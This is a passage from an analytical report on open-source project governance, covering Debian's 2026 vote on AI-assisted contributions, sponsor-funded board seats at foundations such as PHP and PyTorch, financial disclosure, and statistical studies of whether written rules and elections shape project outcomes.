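Debian used the procedure in August 2026 to decide whether contributors could use large language models in their work. The ballot had eight proposals, ranging from a ban to permission with conditions, and 425 of 1,045 developers voted (Debian 2026). The ban would have amended Debian's Social Contract, one of its founding documents, so it needed three times as many votes for it as against, but it got 144 for and 257 against. The winning proposal neither endorses nor prohibits the tools. It holds contributors responsible for what they submit and encourages, but does not require, them to disclose AI use. It beat its closest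 rival, a proposal to ask contributors to disclose substantial AI use, by 203 to 148. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) has the full text of all eight proposals.

Such votes are rare. Debian lists six resolutions that it decided between its leadership elections of 2018 and 2026, on subjects such as non-free firmware, European legislation and the voting rules. None has a title about overruling a leader. Another resolution, in 2025, would have declared that an AI model without its original training data or program does not meet Debian's standards for free software. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records that its proposer withdrew it. The power to overrule may still influence leaders who never face such a vote, but this is as hard to test as the influence of possible forks.

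### What the written record is for

Written reasons help the losing side look for an alternative that meets the objections. Meyer could ask about an explicit keyword because the council had explained what was wrong with the original design. Written reasons can also make a defeat easier to accept. Edge reported that both van Rossum and Warsaw were disappointed by the 2022 ruling but understood the reasoning.

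Votes by a large electorate are worse at recording the reasons for a decision. Supporters of each of Debian's eight proposals gave arguments or principles for it, but the ballots are secret and contain only rankings. Anyone who wants to propose the ban again therefore has to guess whether it failed because voters liked the tools, thought a ban unenforceable or did not want to amend the Social Contract.

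Records also help a project when people leave. Coghlan could settle a point in 2025 by quoting a ruling from 2022, without asking anyone who had been on the council then. PEP 1 requires similar records for long-term delegations of the council's authority, showing later councils what their predecessors delegated, why, and when the arrangement might no longer be needed. All the proposals are text files in a public archive that keeps every revision, so readers can see how an idea changed and how it ended.

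The third use is appeal, where the projects differ most. Python's council is the "court of final appeal" for disputes that nothing else has resolved. Developers can complain to it about a delegate, but PEP 13 gives them no procedure for overturning the council's own rulings. They can instead submit a better proposal, elect other people or try to remove the council. Debian's developers can reverse a decision directly. At Apache, nobody can appeal against a justified veto, but if a project becomes completely deadlocked, the foundation's board can see this in the project's voting records and step in.

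### Delay, and who has time to take part

PEP 690, the first proposal for lazy imports in Python, failed after seven months. Python's developers waited three and a half years from its first draft for a ruling in favour of lazy imports, though some of that time went into improving the design. The second proposal took only a month, which suggests that the procedure need not be slow when people have already had most of the argument.

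Debian's formal procedure for its vote on language models took just over five weeks, from 23 July to 28 August 2026. But Lucas Nussbaum had already circulated a draft in February, in *General Resolution on AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), and planned to wait only a couple of days before submitting it. Debian's rules limit the length of the official discussion but not the time before it.

Public discussion also favours people with time to spare. The thread on PEP 810 had reached 94 posts by its third day. Someone whose employer pays them to work on Python can read and answer them all, but a volunteer with another job probably can't. Lazy consensus is even harder on busy people because it treats their silence as agreement, and an employer cap doesn't address either problem.

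Quorums, which set a minimum number of participants, help a little. Debian's is low. With 1,045 developers, an option needs only 49 of them to prefer it to "none of the above". Mautic, an open-source marketing program, mostly decides by lazy consensus, but any voting member can ask for a quorum if they explain publicly why a decision needs one. The leaders of the team concerned should normally agree to the request.

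People can also use rules to avoid a disagreement. The Apache Software Foundation warns in its voting guide that people who dislike conflict look for a substitute for resolving it, such as a rule or somebody in charge, and that these substitutes rarely work as well.

### Changing the work and publishing it

Python's rules make a change harder to reverse once it has been released. Before a release, the council can normally withdraw its acceptance of a proposal if building the feature reveals a fundamental flaw. After that, the developers have to phase the feature out through the regular process for retiring features, which may require a new proposal. The council can still reject a released feature if its acceptance was provisional.

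Apache separates the two steps more sharply, letting one person stop a change but not a release. This suits software, where the project can fix a bad release with another one the next week. For a jointly built model, a change to the training code is easy to undo before training starts, but publishing the weights is irreversible, so the release decision should have the stricter rule. Giving every committee member a veto would probably go too far, because a partner who wanted to keep the model private could find a technical reason to block its release indefinitely. A two-thirds majority and a waiting period, with reasons published in advance, would be harder to abuse.

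New Apache projects also need outside approval to publish a release. The project's members vote first, and then the committee that supervises all new projects holds the binding vote, according to the Apache Incubator. Routine changes don't need this approval, and the committee stops supervising releases once the project graduates. An AI project could similarly let contributors run development and ask outside reviewers to approve only releases.

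Mautic's rules may be the easiest to adapt, because they set the time for discussion partly by how hard a decision is to reverse. Easily reversed decisions need at least 36 hours. For decisions that affect several teams, cost money and would be hard to undo, the rules strongly advise a longer period, generally two weeks or more. In an AI project, the longer period would apply to publishing the weights and to starting the main training run, which uses computing time that the project can't get back.

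## What sponsors' money buys and what foundations disclose

Companies can gain influence over an open-source foundation by giving it money, as well as by employing people who win its elections. In *How many open source board seats can sponsorship buy?*, Robertson (2026) counted the board seats that companies could gain by paying at nine organisations on 15 November 2026. Payment brings a seat under the written rules of two of them, one equal vote at another two, and only recognition, such as a logo on a website, at three. The remaining two, the database projects MariaDB and MySQL, fit none of these categories.

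Robertson chose the nine for comparison with WordPress, a program for running websites, so the proportions may not hold for open source in general. Robertson discloses working for a company that hosts WordPress sites and having a former employer that sponsors two of the nine. The counts are easy to check because they come from public rules.

### Seats, votes and logos

The PHP Foundation pays developers to work on PHP, a programming language for websites. A Platinum sponsorship costs $100,000 a year. The foundation's governance rules set the board at five to ten seats. Platinum sponsors can fill up to three, other sponsors up to four, and community representatives get at least three. Sponsors can therefore hold seven of ten seats, and Robertson found that they held six.

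A Silver sponsor pays $12,000 a year and gets a seat on the PHP Foundation's advisory board, which makes no decisions. But if the directors reject one of the advisory board's formal recommendations, they have to publish their reasons within 30 days. A joint AI project could easily copy this rule for a panel of outside reviewers.

The OpenJS Foundation, which supports software written in JavaScript, has no limit on paid seats. The foundation says each Platinum member appoints one director, Gold and Silver members elect theirs, and a council drawn from the foundation's projects elects three community directors. Robertson counted four of the board's eight seats as paid, or five including the chair, who held a Silver seat in 2025.

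A membership fee buys one equal vote at the TYPO3 Association, which supports a program for managing websites, and at W3C, which sets technical standards for the web. W3C's fees depend on a member's size and revenue, but every member has one vote, according to Robertson's *What does open source sponsorship buy* (2026). Members elect seven of W3C's 11 directors. Equal voting stops a rich company from buying extra votes, though organisations that can't afford the fee have no vote.

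Sponsors of Drupal, Joomla and WordPress, three other programs for running websites, get only recognition. The Drupal Association even gives voting rights to members who pay nothing. Refusing to sell seats doesn't keep companies out of power, however. WordPress's leadership still leans towards one employer, as Robertson (2026) found in *Who holds open source leadership when companies pay for the code?*

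Sponsors of the MariaDB Foundation can buy places in a pool of potential directors, but the foundation's bylaws don't mention the pool. Company representatives hold five of the nine board seats, and Robertson could not establish whether payment got them those seats. MySQL has no board seats for sponsors to buy because Oracle owns it.

### Why the seventh seat matters

The PHP Foundation's board needs the votes of two-thirds of all ten directors, which means seven, to approve strategic decisions, including the budget. The six directors from sponsors can't pass a proposal alone, and the other four can block it if they vote together. If a sponsor took one of those four seats, the seven sponsor directors could pass anything they agreed on.

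More generally, if a board has *n* directors and a proposal needs *t* votes, then *n* − *t* + 1 directors can block it. The PHP Foundation guarantees the community three seats, but whether three are enough depends on the size of the board:

| Directors | Votes needed | Directors needed to block | Most seats sponsors can hold | Can three community directors block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
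| 8 | 6 | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 | No |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 | No |

The board had eight members at the end of 2025, according to *The PHP Foundation Impact and Transparency Report 2025* (Barron, 2026). At that size, three community directors could have blocked a strategic decision. The board now has ten members, and blocking a decision takes four votes. The community is guaranteed only three seats, but a fourth seat is currently outside the sponsors' control, so those four directors can still block a decision together.

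Changing the size of the board normally takes a two-thirds vote, but a simple majority can pass a proposal that has failed at least four times, with at least four weeks between votes. Six sponsors could use this exception to shrink the board to nine when a community director's term ended, which would give them exactly two-thirds of the seats.

The directors also choose their own successors. In March 2026 they voted in Matt Stauffer as a community representative (PHP Foundation, 2026). In September they unanimously approved Brent Roose for the Platinum seat of JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, where he replaced another of its employees (Barron, 2026, *Roman Pronskiy Leaves The PHP Foundation Board and Brent Roose Joins*). Sponsors therefore have a large say in who represents the community, which probably matters more than the exact number of community seats.

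OpenJS is close to the same threshold. If the chair counts as a paid director, the board has five paid directors and three from the community. A two-thirds vote of the eight directors takes six votes, so the community directors can block it if they vote together. If one more company became a Platinum member, six of the nine seats would be paid, and the community directors could no longer block a two-thirds vote.

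This assumes that sponsors vote together, but they are separate companies with different interests and may well disagree. The PHP board also doesn't decide what goes into the language. In *Integrating Community Feedback into Foundation Strategy Part 2* (2026), the PHP Foundation describes itself as a facilitator of technical work, not the driver of decisions. But the foundation's developers wrote about 42% of the changes to PHP's core in 2025, so control over their budget still brings considerable influence.

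### Who pays and who decides in AI foundations

The Linux Foundation hosts many smaller foundations, three of which house AI software. *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2025) catalogues companies' commercial reasons for 43 donations of software to them. Each of the three has a governing board that handles money and a separate technical committee. Companies buy seats on the governing boards and on some of the technical committees.

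PyTorch is a library of code for building and training AI models. In 2022 Meta announced it was handing PyTorch to a new foundation, whose first board would have representatives from AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia. The newer Agentic AI Foundation houses open standards and software for AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks. The table is based on the PyTorch charter of January 2026, from the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, and the membership terms of the Agentic AI Foundation. The fees shown are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

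| | PyTorch Foundation | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 a year; one board seat each | $350,000 a year; one board seat each, limited to eight members |
| Gold | $150,000 a year; one board seat for every three members | $200,000 a year; members elect someone to a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000 a year; one board seat for every ten members, up to three | $5,000 to $75,000 a year; no board seat |
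| Non-profits and universities | Free; the board may admit one representative for all of them | Free; no vote and no board seat |
| Technical committee | One person per Platinum member, one for every three Gold members, and one from each participating project | One person per Platinum member |

(PyTorch's Gold and Silver members get at least one seat per tier, however few they are.)

PyTorch's board itself picks the Gold and Silver representatives from the members' nominees, so the companies in those tiers don't freely choose who speaks for them. Individual contributors have no vote. Their route to the board runs through the technical council, where each participating project has a representative and whose members elect a chair with a board seat. (The charter's list of people who may attend board meetings omits this chair, presumably by mistake.)

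The PyTorch board approves the budget and looks after the trademarks. The charter bars it from managing the technical work, including the choice of licence and the rules for promoting contributors, so companies can't use the board to overrule the lead maintainer, the developer in charge of the code, on a technical question. But the board can remove the lead maintainer if four-fifths of its members agree. On a board of 15, that would take 12 votes, so any four directors could prevent it.

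The technical council coordinates the foundation's projects, recommends how to divide resources among them and votes on which new ones get a representative. It doesn't manage PyTorch's code either. Anyone can take part in the council's meetings, according to the PyTorch Foundation, while the board meets in private unless a majority decides otherwise.

The PyTorch Foundation tells prospective members that they can "influence technical priorities, approaches, and code". Companies can do this by assigning engineers to the work, which is consistent with the charter, but the pitch suggests that money and technical direction are less separate than they appear in the charter. Boehm, in *Navigating AI and Digital Sovereignty Through Open Governance*, makes a similar pitch on behalf of the Linux Foundation's European branch, arguing that organisations should take part in governing the projects they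 depend on because it helps them influence those projects.

At the Agentic AI Foundation, the governing board and the Technical Committee hardly check each other. The same eight Platinum companies have guaranteed seats on the board and supply the whole committee, which sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals, according to the foundation. A Platinum member also chairs each of the seven new working groups. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings, which are recorded. In February, the foundation appointed David Nalley, of Amazon Web Services, as chair of the governing board (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) reports that the Agentic AI Foundation had 190 member organisations by May, so about 4% of members hold all the guaranteed board seats.

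LF AI & Data, the oldest of the three, hosts AI and data projects. Its predecessor, LF Deep Learning, had a charter under which the technical council reported to the governing board (Linux Foundation, 2018). In May 2026, LF AI & Data's *Governing Board* listed eight members. Two corporate groups employed five of them: two worked for Red Hat, one for its owner IBM, one for Huawei and one for Huawei's subsidiary Futurewei. However, one of the Red Hat employees was on the board as chair of the technical council.

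The Linux Foundation allows at most two directors from the same corporate group on its main board. A group includes parent companies and their subsidiaries. This definition is important for any AI project that wants an employer cap, because otherwise a company could get around the cap by counting its subsidiary as a different employer.

Under these terms, a group of universities that joined the PyTorch Foundation to support a jointly built model would share at most one board seat, and the board could refuse them even that. They would have more control if the foundation hosted the model as a project, because the project's technical leaders would choose its licence and contribution rules. But whoever approves the training budget can decide whether there will be a model to release.

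### The Linux Foundation's individual members

The Linux Foundation's individual members could elect directors until January 2016, when the foundation removed that right. The Open Source Initiative's *FLOSS Foundations Board and Membership Selections*, an old table of how open-source foundations choose their leaders, lists voting by these members.

The developer Matthew Garrett pointed out the change and its timing. Karen Sandler had recently announced plans to run for one of these seats. Sandler ran the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that was funding a lawsuit against VMware, a Linux Foundation member, over Linux's licence. Jim Zemlin, the foundation's executive director, replied that the same directors were staying and the balance between companies and community had not changed. Zemlin said the new way of recruiting community directors was similar to other organisations'.

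The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the foundation wanted to keep Sandler out. It's clearer that the change made community directors less independent. Under the Linux Foundation's *Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2024), Platinum members appoint up to 20 directors, Gold members elect three and Silver members elect one. The board appoints up to five more, including one from the foundation's technical advisory board, and two-thirds of the directors can dismiss any of those five without giving a reason. A community director whom the other directors chose and can dismiss is in a weaker position to oppose them than one whom outsiders elected, and Zemlin's defence doesn't address this.

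Four months later, the Python Software Foundation's directors voted 11–0 to abolish the membership category for sponsors (Python Software Foundation, 2016). The foundation said this would make it easier to sign up sponsors, because members would no longer have to vote on each new one.

### What foundations publish

Contributors who can't vote on a foundation's budget may still be able to read it. Robertson (2026) compared eight organisations in *Does publishing open source finances give members a say?* and found that the amount of detail they publish varies widely. The PHP Foundation publishes every transaction through Open Collective, a service that holds money for projects and keeps public ledgers. Open Collective's *PHP Foundation* page shows who gave money and how much. The TYPO3 Association publishes its accounts, an auditor's report and its next budget. At the less detailed end, Joomla's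 foundation posts an unaudited statement of profit and loss.

US non-profits also file a publicly available annual tax return, Form 990, which covers income, broad categories of spending and the pay of senior staff. The public version usually leaves out donors' names, so readers need a sponsor list to learn who gave money. Returns can also be confusing. In its return for 2024, the WordPress Foundation answered no to a question about audited accounts in one part, and yes in another part for accounts that cover a wider group of organisations. Robertson found no explanation in the return.

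Unlike financial accounts, board minutes can show how directors reached a decision. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which maintains the definition of open source, publishes minutes that list each motion, who proposed and seconded it, and the result. The PHP Foundation has to post notes of its board meetings but can discuss some business in private. PyTorch's charter requires regular spending reports to the governing board but doesn't require the foundation to publish its accounts or minutes.

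None of the eight organisations lets people outside the board vote on the annual budget. TYPO3 comes closest, because its members vote on which community ideas to fund. But only 112 of its 1,134 members took part in its 2026 assembly, so a vote on money may not attract many more people than other votes. Disclosure is most useful where readers can act on what they learn, for instance by electing different directors.

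### The grant that Python's foundation refused

The Python Software Foundation publishes annual reports and tax returns. Members can see from these how much it spends on its US conference and on grants. Those who dislike the balance can raise it with the directors or vote for new ones.

Foundations' accounts show little about the conditions attached to funding. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation withdrew its proposal for a two-year, $1.5 million grant from the US National Science Foundation. The money would have paid for security work, including tools to detect malicious software in Python's online package index. The annual amount would have equalled about a sixth of the Python Software Foundation's 2023 spending.

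The government had recommended the proposal for funding. The grant's terms required the foundation to affirm that it did not run, and would not run during the grant, programmes promoting diversity, equity and inclusion in violation of federal anti-discrimination law. This applied to everything the foundation did, not only the security work, and the government could have reclaimed money already spent if the foundation breached the terms. The foundation considers support for a diverse community part of its mission, and its directors voted unanimously to withdraw the proposal.

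A funder can therefore influence a foundation without having a seat or a vote. If the directors had accepted the $1.5 million, the accounts would have shown the amount but probably not the condition. They refused it, so the accounts show neither, and outsiders know the terms only because the foundation chose to explain its decision. A joint AI project that relies on a government or a cloud company for computing time could face similar demands, perhaps about who may use the model or when it is released. The project should publish the conditions on its support as well as the amounts.

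### Work that never reaches the accounts

The largest gap in most foundations' accounts is probably the work of company employees. For example, the Python Software Foundation's accounts don't include what Meta spent developing lazy imports, because the foundation didn't pay for that work. About 58% of the changes to PHP's core in 2025 came from people outside the PHP Foundation's team. The PHP Foundation's ledger records every payment the foundation made but can't show who paid those people, if anyone did.

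Some foundations disclose donated staff time separately. The PHP Foundation reported that JetBrains sponsored its executive director in 2025. The foundation's rules require the board to approve any such outside funding, put the terms in writing and review them every year. This is a sensible precaution because the executive director helps set the strategy and raises money from sponsors.

Donated computing is also easy to miss. PyTorch's members can give cash, credits or equipment for automatically testing its code. Under the instructions for Form 990, organisations leave donated services and the free use of equipment out of their revenue. Suppose a joint AI project receives $500,000 in cash, five engineers whose employers pay them $200,000 each, and a million hours of processor time worth $2 an hour. These contributions are worth $3.5 million in total, but the cash accounts would show only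 a seventh of that. BigCode, a joint project that built models for writing code, published some of its costs.

Other arrangements may be secret. Robertson tried to find out whether web-hosting companies can pay for a place on WordPress's list of hosts. The public record contains a 2021 statement that nobody can and a sworn account of confidential partnerships. It also contains an allegation, which the other side denies, with the company's name blacked out. A routine financial report would not answer the question.

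A joint AI project could close much of this gap by publishing each partner's cash, staff time and processor hours, with the conditions attached. It could then compare those contributions with the partners' seats and votes. But a record of hours can't show what an employee's manager asked for, or whether the employee felt free to disagree.

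## What statistical studies of open-source governance find

Researchers have analysed the written rules, emails and code contributions of hundreds of open-source projects. The six studies in this section provide some evidence about how closely projects follow their written rules and how other companies respond when one company gives up control. They can't show whether elections work, because none of them compares projects that elect their leaders with similar projects that don't.

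### Counting roles and rules

Researchers have to quantify governance to compare it across projects, which is hard when role titles are unreliable. Oliveira and colleagues recorded which of 45 skills, such as reviewing code or resolving conflicts, each role in their 54 governance files required. They tried several computer methods for grouping the roles by skill, but the groups depended heavily on the settings because many roles combined several jobs. A maintainer in one project might review code, prepare releases and sort bug reports, while another project had a separate role for each. Three of the researchers eventually sorted the roles by hand and accepted a classification only if all three agreed.

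Core maintainers were the largest group, with 50 of more than 130 roles. They also had the widest range of duties, so a few people in these projects hold much of the power and are probably overworked. Descriptions of steering committees emphasised management and communication and hardly mentioned technical skills.

Oliveira and colleagues deliberately did not study whether any of these arrangements made projects more successful. Their difficulties show that such a study could mislead if it recorded only whether a project has a steering committee, because it would treat committees with very different powers as the same.

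Noori and colleagues had a larger sample and could follow changes over time. They sorted the roles in each governance file into 20 categories and the actions into seven, then counted how many categories each file's first and latest versions used. Because later versions are usually longer, they repeated the count with an equal number of statements from each version.

| Average per file | First version | Latest version | Increase | Increase with equal length |
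|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of role | 3.46 | 3.95 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Categories of action | 3.86 | 4.46 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

More than half of the growth, but not all, therefore disappears once length is equal. Noori and colleagues also used entropy to measure how evenly each file spreads its statements across the categories, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of statements in each category. A file with statements about only one kind of role scores 0, one with statements split equally between two kinds scores 1, and one with statements split equally among four scores 2. The average for roles rose very slightly, from 1.78 to 1.87.

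The sample is also smaller than 637 projects, because only 279 had versions from different days and the table draws on at most 266 of those. The researchers inferred that founders were in charge before the first governance file because GitHub gives control to whoever creates a project, but they did not observe founders handing over power.

For the question of elections, the most relevant result is one that Noori and colleagues don't emphasise. Statements about candidates for office made up about 1.3% of the total in both versions, and statements about steering committees about 2.6%. Neither share changed measurably. The share for oversight roles did grow, from 1.6% to 2.7%, but with 20 categories to test, the researchers warn that some apparent changes will be due to chance. (Their text also reports much larger shifts between categories than their tables do, so the overall counts are more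 reliable.)

### Rules and emails at Apache

Governance files don't show whether anyone follows the rules. Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Run How We Say We Run?*, compared rules with recorded activity in 208 projects that had joined the Apache Incubator, the programme for new Apache projects. A project leaves the Incubator either by retiring or by graduating to become a full Apache project. To graduate, it needs at least two releases, an acceptable licence, and developers from at least three organisations.

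The researchers broke the Incubator's policies into 422 rules. They then used language software to split about 724,000 developer emails into single activities. For example, one developer wrote that they would be away over New Year and couldn't help with a release. The software split this into one activity about schedules and another about releases. The researchers kept the kinds of activity that recurred and sorted them, along with the rules, into 42 topics. A language model then scored each activity from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the closest rule on the same topic.

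Topics with more rules did not have significantly more activity (the correlation was 0.23). The Incubator has many rules about committees and licensing but few about bugs and patches, where developers spend much of their time. But on topics with many rules, the emails resembled the rules more closely (the correlation was 0.74). Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that developers respect detailed policies even when they focus mostly on other topics.

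The second correlation is probably too high. The score uses only the closest rule, and an email has more chances of a good match on a topic with thirty rules than on a topic with two, so some of the correlation would appear even if developers had never read the rules.

The researchers also tested what predicted graduation. Activity and similarity on the most heavily regulated topics mostly did not predict it, but projects whose emails about voting were closer to Apache's voting rules were more likely to graduate. A one-standard-deviation increase in this similarity multiplied the odds of graduating by about 2.5, enough to raise an even chance to about 72%.

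Of the six studies' findings, this one comes closest to showing that democratic procedures help, but the evidence is weak. The result was not statistically significant in a simpler model that left out the amount of activity on each topic. The researchers also chose 11 predictors from 89 candidates and tested them on the same projects they had used to choose them, which makes those 11 look more reliable than they are. The result did hold when they removed the rules that apply only at the end of incubation.

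Cause and effect could also run in several directions. Chakraborti and colleagues cite an earlier study by Atkisson, which found that a project's chances of graduating were related to who managed it. A good mentor might teach a project to run votes properly and also help it graduate in other ways. Chakraborti and colleagues found that more discussion of progress reports was associated with lower odds of graduating, but they think this is because the Incubator asks struggling projects to report more often. Reporting may also sometimes harm a project. Apache Gossip, a small project, struggled with the burden of reporting and eventually retired.

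All 208 projects worked under the same Apache rules, so the study compares how they talked about voting rather than comparing projects that vote with projects that don't. It also misses many of the votes most like elections, those on admitting new developers, because Apache projects typically hold them on private mailing lists.

### Early leaders on wikis

The sociologist Robert Michels argued in 1911 that even democratic organisations end up under the control of a few leaders as they grow, a claim known as the iron law of oligarchy. Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill tested it in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), using records of internal activity from 683 wikis, and concluded that it holds for this kind of community. As the wikis grew, a small group of original members kept the positions of formal authority, did more of the administrative work, and used their authority to restrict contributions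 from experienced members.

The main weakness is that the same behaviour can have a harmless explanation. A large wiki attracts more vandalism and more disputes, and experienced administrators may be the best people to deal with them. Concentrated power can also accompany success. Noori and colleagues cite research finding that the most successful self-hosted game communities gave their administrators even more power than usual.

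Wiki administrators generally don't serve fixed terms, so the study can't show whether regular elections would have prevented early leaders from keeping control. Python's elections suggest they might not, since voters have re-elected some council members year after year. But voters may re-elect people because they do the job well, and the number of terms served isn't enough to distinguish this from entrenchment.

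### PyTorch before and after the foundation

The best evidence about a change of control comes from PyTorch, which Meta handed to a foundation in September 2022. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) studies how this affected contributions. The move changed who could decide PyTorch's future, but other companies' right to use the code stayed the same because PyTorch was open source both before and after.

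Yue and Nagle expected the change to matter most to chip makers, because of what economists call a hold-up problem. A chip maker has to write code that makes PyTorch work with its chips. After that, Meta could drop support for the chips and make the investment worthless. A company that builds applications with PyTorch has less to fear, because it depends on general features that all users share. If fear of Meta's control had been discouraging contributions, chip makers should have responded more strongly than application developers.

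The data cover 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023. Yue and Nagle worked out each contributor's employer from email addresses and online profiles, then recorded whether the person contributed code each month, and how much. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition period because a few companies had heard about the plan privately.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes between groups. Suppose that 10% of chip makers' contributors were active in a typical month before the move and 14% after it, while the share for other companies rose from 10% to 11%. The chip makers' extra increase is three percentage points. A further comparison uses TensorFlow, Google's rival library, which did not change its governance. If chip makers' contributors to TensorFlow also gained one point more than other companies' contributors, that leaves two points for PyTorch's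 change of control to explain. (These numbers are invented.)

Participation by outside companies rose by about 25% and stayed higher. The increase came from chip makers, while application developers and cloud companies participated at the same rate as before. Meta's contributions rose at first and then fell. Yue and Nagle call the fall small in their abstract but sharp in their introduction. They found only a small net increase in contributors. According to Osborne's *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an earlier draft of their paper found no net increase in activity.

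A large rise in other companies' contributions could have so little effect overall because Meta's employees made about 71% of the code contributions over the project's history, while other companies' employees made about 18%. If other companies' contributions grew by a quarter, a fall of about 6% in Meta's would cancel the gain. A joint AI project with one dominant partner faces the same risk, because sharing control may attract others but give the largest contributor less reason to stay involved.

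Yue and Nagle acknowledge that their study covers only one event and has no group of PyTorch contributors unaffected by the change. The effect of the change is also hard to isolate because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after the announcement, and the boom that followed gave every chip maker a new reason to support the most popular AI software. The comparison with TensorFlow accounts for this only if the boom made both libraries equally attractive to chip makers, and PyTorch was already the favourite of researchers. The division between chip makers and cloud companies is also imprecise, since Amazon is classed as a cloud company but designs its own AI chips.

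Even if the foundation caused the increase, it did not do so through elections, because ordinary contributors gained no vote. Meta also kept some practical control, since only its employees could give final approval to code changes as of July 2024. The result is better evidence for sharing control among companies than for giving it to a community.

### Why companies donate AI software

Osborne studied why companies transferred 43 AI software projects to the Linux Foundation between May 2018 and October 2022. The sources were the companies' pitches to the foundation, their later blog posts, a questionnaire and 12 interviews. Maintainers of 16 projects answered the questionnaire, and these are the shares who called each motive important:

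| Motive | Share |
|---|---|
| Attracting new contributors | 100% |
| Increasing use of the software | 88% |
| Using the foundation's support services | 87% |
| Moving to open governance | 81% |
| Improving the company's reputation | 75% |
| Speeding up development | 69% |
| Influencing industry standards | 63% |

With so few respondents, one person changes a figure by about six percentage points. But the order fits what the maintainers told Osborne in interviews, where they mostly described open governance as a means to something else. One maintainer called the donation a trade in which the company gave up full control in the hope that a community would help it achieve its own goals. Another said that companies avoid contributing to a project that a potential competitor started. This supports Yue and Nagle's explanation for the chip makers, although it comes from people who had already chosen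 to donate.

Some motives for donating a project had little to do with company strategy. The maintainer of Ludwig, a tool for building AI models, donated it so that it would survive a reorganisation and the maintainer's own departure. Two maintainers of Kedro, a data-science tool, were glad to use chat services that their employer had restricted. Managers made the decision to donate in 7 of the 16 cases, developers in 6, and people with both roles in 2.

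The donations didn't always bring what the companies wanted. One maintainer had rejected outside contributions because they weren't good enough, and another said that training newcomers takes time and money. A third observed that the original developers usually continue to drive a project after it adopts open governance. Large companies can also dominate the work inside a foundation. Osborne cites research showing that about 10% of companies made 80% of the code contributions to OpenStack, the cloud software.

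Osborne did not interview companies that had considered donating but decided against it, so the study can't show how they differ from those that donated. None of PyTorch's maintainers answered the questionnaire, and the study's account of Meta's motives includes speculation by people at other projects. Companies may also keep their less flattering reasons to themselves. Both this study and the one on PyTorch have links to the Linux Foundation, which they examine. Osborne was a research contractor for the foundation, and Nagle's laboratory receives money from it. Both disclose this, and Osborne's funding for the study came from elsewhere.

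### Why projects with elections might do better anyway

The main obstacle to learning the effects of governance from these studies is that projects choose their own. A company that expects a project to attract partners has more reason to donate it to a foundation, and a project with hundreds of contributors has more reason to hold elections than one with three. Projects with elections may therefore do better even if the elections have no effect.

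Here is an invented example with 200 projects, in which 90% of large projects and 50% of small ones survive for five years, whether or not they hold elections:

| | Projects | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Large, with elections | 80 | 72 |
| Large, without elections | 20 | 18 |
| Small, with elections | 20 | 10 |
| Small, without elections | 80 | 40 |

Of the 100 projects with elections, 82 survive, compared with 58 of the 100 without. The 24-percentage-point gap comes entirely from project size. A researcher could avoid wrongly crediting elections for it by comparing projects of similar size. It's much harder to adjust for differences that nobody records, such as how much contributors trust each other or how willing the founder is to share power.

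Projects can also adopt more rules because they have succeeded. Chakraborti and colleagues cite earlier research on projects hosted by SourceForge, an older site, which found that governance was generally informal and became more formal as communities grew. Noori and colleagues call clear definitions of roles a sign of a project's health. They may be right, but a healthy project could write more rules because it has more people to coordinate, and in that case a struggling project wouldn't become healthy by copying them.

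Most of these studies count things that computers record automatically, such as code contributions and emails, which are poor measures of good decisions. Python's council rejected the first proposal for lazy imports in 2022 and accepted a better design three years later. The rejection prevented a lot of coding, so a count of contributions would have made it look like a failure. In an AI project, the same measure would make a committee that delayed a dangerous model look less productive than one that published it.

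PyTorch has the same problem. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) promised that a diverse board would make decisions openly. The number of code contributions doesn't show whether the board did so or decided well. The four major releases that the PyTorch Foundation reported for 2025 don't show this either, since Meta might have produced as many by itself.

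### Better comparisons

Researchers could learn more by studying many governance changes that happened at different times. The 43 donations in Osborne's study would be a good start. They took place over more than four years, so researchers could compare each donated project with similar ones whose companies had not yet donated them. A single event, such as the release of ChatGPT, would then be less likely to explain the whole result. This comparison would test the effect of joining a foundation. To test the effect of elections, researchers would have to make the same comparison for projects that introduced them, after checking that the projects in both groups had been developing similarly beforehand.

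Researchers would also need better measures of success, preferably chosen before they saw the results. They could count how often a project reversed its decisions, or how many contributors stayed after losing an argument. Independent experts could judge a sample of decisions without knowing which projects had elections.

A randomised trial would be the most convincing kind of study. A foundation could recruit new projects willing to accept either system, then choose by lottery which of them elect a committee. Even if elections raised the share of projects that graduate from 70% to 85%, which would be a large effect, the trial would need about 118 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The Apache Incubator took in just over 300 projects in its first two decades, or about 15 a year, so it would need nearly 16 years to recruit enough.

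Several foundations could run the trial together and finish sooner. Even a joint trial couldn't test elections on jointly built AI models, because there are too few of them to fill two groups. A trial on software projects could show whether elections help people who write code together, but not whether they would work when a committee controls a training budget or decides whether to publish a model.

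## Two case histories of elections that lost trust

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the definition of open source, held yearly votes for its board from 2013 to 2025. In 2025, it left three candidates out of the count after voting had closed. The next year it cancelled the vote. Contributors to NixOS, an open-source operating system, won the right to elect a steering committee in 2024. Less than a year later, five of the project's moderators resigned and accused that committee of interfering in their work. Because both disputes happened largely in public, they show more than counts of code contributions can about how elections go wrong.

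### Elections that only advise

OSI decides which licences meet its definition, but it can't make anyone accept its rulings. Its influence depends on governments, companies and developers respecting them.

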